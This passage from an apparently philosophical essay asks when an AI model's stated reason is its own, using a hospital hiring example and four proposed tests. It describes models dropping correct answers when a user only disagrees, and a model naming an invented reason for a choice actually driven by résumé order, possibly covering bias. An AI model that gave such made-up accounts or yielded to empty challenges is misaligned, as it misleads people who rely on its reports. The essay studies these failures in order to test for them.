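Some people would say that none of these could own a reason because a model has no beliefs or intentions. It learned to continue text, and it can write "I prefer B" because those words are a likely continuation, without having any preference. Davidson thought that desires show in feelings as well as in the actions they explain, and nobody has shown that a model feels anything. A model also ordinarily loses nothing by breaking a commitment. A person who keeps changing their reasons loses other people's trust, while a model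 can start the next conversation with no record of the last one.

The opposing view is that beliefs and intentions are states that play certain roles, whatever they are made of. Davidson also stressed that we rely on a standard of rationality when we attribute beliefs and desires to people. One might extend this to any system whose behaviour makes sense in those terms. Some evidence suggests that models have states that play part of the role of intentions. Before Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit", its network already represented the word. Activations from before a word appeared also affected whether Claude later said it had meant that word.

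That evidence supports the claim that models plan a few words ahead within a conversation, but it doesn't show that they have lasting aims or care about keeping promises. A sensible position is that models may have enough of an intention to choose B for a reason, but not yet enough of these other traits to take responsibility for the choice as a person does. The hospital can test much of what matters without settling which of a model's states count as beliefs.

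### Four conditions that can come apart

The philosophical accounts suggest four separate conditions. Davidson and the basing theorists supply a causal role. The climber and the spilled tea show why the decision must also be sensitive to the content of the reason, which Fischer and Ravizza require in their own way. Peacocke's example points to consistency across cases, and Brandom's account to answerability. For the certificate, the hospital could test them like this:

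| Condition | What the hospital would do | What would count in the reason's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Remove the certificate from B's résumé, and look inside the network for other routes to the same choice | The preference for B weakens, or weakens once the other routes are blocked |
| Sensitivity to the reason | Say that the certificate has expired, or that the job doesn't need it | The preference weakens when the certificate is worth less, but not when only the wording changes |
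| Consistency across cases | Give the certificate to other candidates, and vary their names and the order | The certificate counts about equally each time |
| Answerability to challenge | Dispute the reason with evidence, then with a bare "Are you sure?" | The model revises its claim after the evidence and defends it after the empty challenge |

The causal test changes the résumé as well as the written comparison, because the certificate could be the real reason the model chose B even if writing it down had no effect on the choice.

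A reason can pass one test for being the model's own and fail another. Suppose any mention of a certificate led the model to write more about that candidate, and the longer passage then led it to recommend them. The certificate would have a causal role, but the model would not be responding to its worth, just as the climber did not decide to let go. A reason can also affect a choice one day and not the next. People are inconsistent in this way too, which suggests that they don't hold to the reason but doesn't prove that it had no effect the first time.

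Answerability is the easiest condition to fake. A model that gives in to everyone will always withdraw a bad reason, but it will also withdraw good ones. Suppose the certificate puts B ahead of A, and the hospital challenges the recommendation in two sets of 100 conversations. The model drops B 80 times when the hospital tells it that the certificate is forged, and 70 times when the hospital merely asks whether it is sure. Only the difference of 10 is a sign that the model was responding to the evidence. Most of the models in Wu's experiments usually gave in to a user who simply disagreed.

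Not every use of "its own reason" requires all four conditions. Causal role and sensitivity bear on whether the model chose B because of the certificate, while consistency and answerability bear on whether it stands behind that reason. An expert who can't put a sound judgement into words may have decided for a reason without being able to stand behind it, and the spokesperson may appear to stand behind a reason that played no part in the decision.

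### When another model began the reasoning

Suppose the hospital saves money by having a cheaper model write the comparison. The hospital places this text in the main model's reasoning as a prefill, and the main model adds two sentences and recommends B. The fact that the cheaper model wrote the reasons doesn't settle whether they are now the main model's own. People get most of their reasons from others. A manager who reads a colleague's report, checks it and finds it convincing can make its reasons their own.

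The important step is the main model's chance to reject the reasons. If it would have corrected a false claim in the comparison, and dropped B if the comparison had shown B to be unqualified, it was using its own way of assessing candidates. If it would have finished any argument it found in its reasoning, the text bypassed that assessment, and the case is closer to direct manipulation. Answering correctly despite a bad argument isn't enough to show adoption, because the model may have ignored the text and gone back to the résumés.

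A prefill also makes the reasons look as if they were already the model's, and Gemma's behaviour suggests that this appearance alone can make a model slower to change its mind. The hospital should therefore run the case twice, once with the comparison in the model's reasoning and once with it in the user's message, labelled as another model's work. If the model accepts the comparison only when it seems to be its own, its decision depends partly on who appears to have written the reasons, when it should depend on the reasons themselves.

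Golob discusses Baron Reed's example of Penny, who once wrote a book defending a position, has forgotten what the position was, and looks it up. Reed says that she learns what she believes. Golob replies, following Matthew Boyle, that the position is Penny's belief only if it now looks true to her, in which case she is using the book as evidence. Similarly, the reasons in the comparison seem to become the main model's own only if it now takes them up, as judged by the tests above, whether it or another model wrote them. But if the hospital wants to know why B's strengths fill most of the comparison, it has to investigate the cheaper model.

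### When an invented reason governs later choices

Suppose the model recommended B because B's résumé came first. When the hospital asked why, the model named the certificate, which had not affected its choice. In the rest of the conversation, it compares 20 more pairs of candidates and favours those with a certificate, whichever résumé comes first.

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that something like this is useful in people. Habits, instincts and social norms guide behaviour as well as reasoning, and they can contain useful information that a person has never put into words. When people rationalize, they work out what beliefs and desires would have made their behaviour reasonable, then adopt some of them. Someone who has always avoided a certain street out of habit might conclude that it is dangerous, and plan a better route next time. The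 explanation is a fiction, since no such reasoning led to the habit, but it can put the information in the habit into a form that later reasoning can use.

Critics have replied that Cushman overestimates how often rationalizations are right, and that any benefit depends on the subject. Others suggest a different benefit, that people who rationalize become more predictable and so more attractive as partners. The two explanations have different implications for the hospital, because a model that keeps to its invented reason is easier to predict even if the reason is a bad one.

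Cushman's argument works only if the original behaviour contained information worth extracting. The order of two résumés contains no information about who can buy medical supplies, so the model's first choice gave it no evidence that the certificate is a good criterion, though it may be one. A rationalization could also turn a bias into a policy. In the experiment with names on résumés, calling a candidate overqualified made an interview less likely. If a model rejected someone because of their name, explained that they were overqualified, and then rejected every overqualified candidate, it would have a consistent reason that began as a cover for the bias.

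In the 20 later comparisons, the certificate can be the model's own reason in all four senses. It affects the choices, and the hospital can test whether the model responds to its value, applies it evenly and defends it properly. This is possible even though the reason began as an invention, just as a person can later act on a principle they first took up from a bad motive.

The certificate still wasn't the reason for the original recommendation, because a later reason can't have caused an earlier act. But the model's reason for continuing to favour B can change. On Ye's account, a person can form a belief first and base it on a reason later. If the hospital asks again at the end of the conversation, swaps the résumés and finds that B still wins because of the certificate, the certificate now supports the recommendation.

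How long a reason keeps influencing decisions depends on where it is stored. A person can hold a new belief for years. The model's reason influences the 20 comparisons because it is in the text of the conversation, and a new conversation starts without it. To keep it, the hospital could save the reason as an instruction, or the developer could train the network to decide by it. Someone would first have to judge whether the certificate deserves that weight, and the model's having once cited it in defence of B is no evidence that it does.
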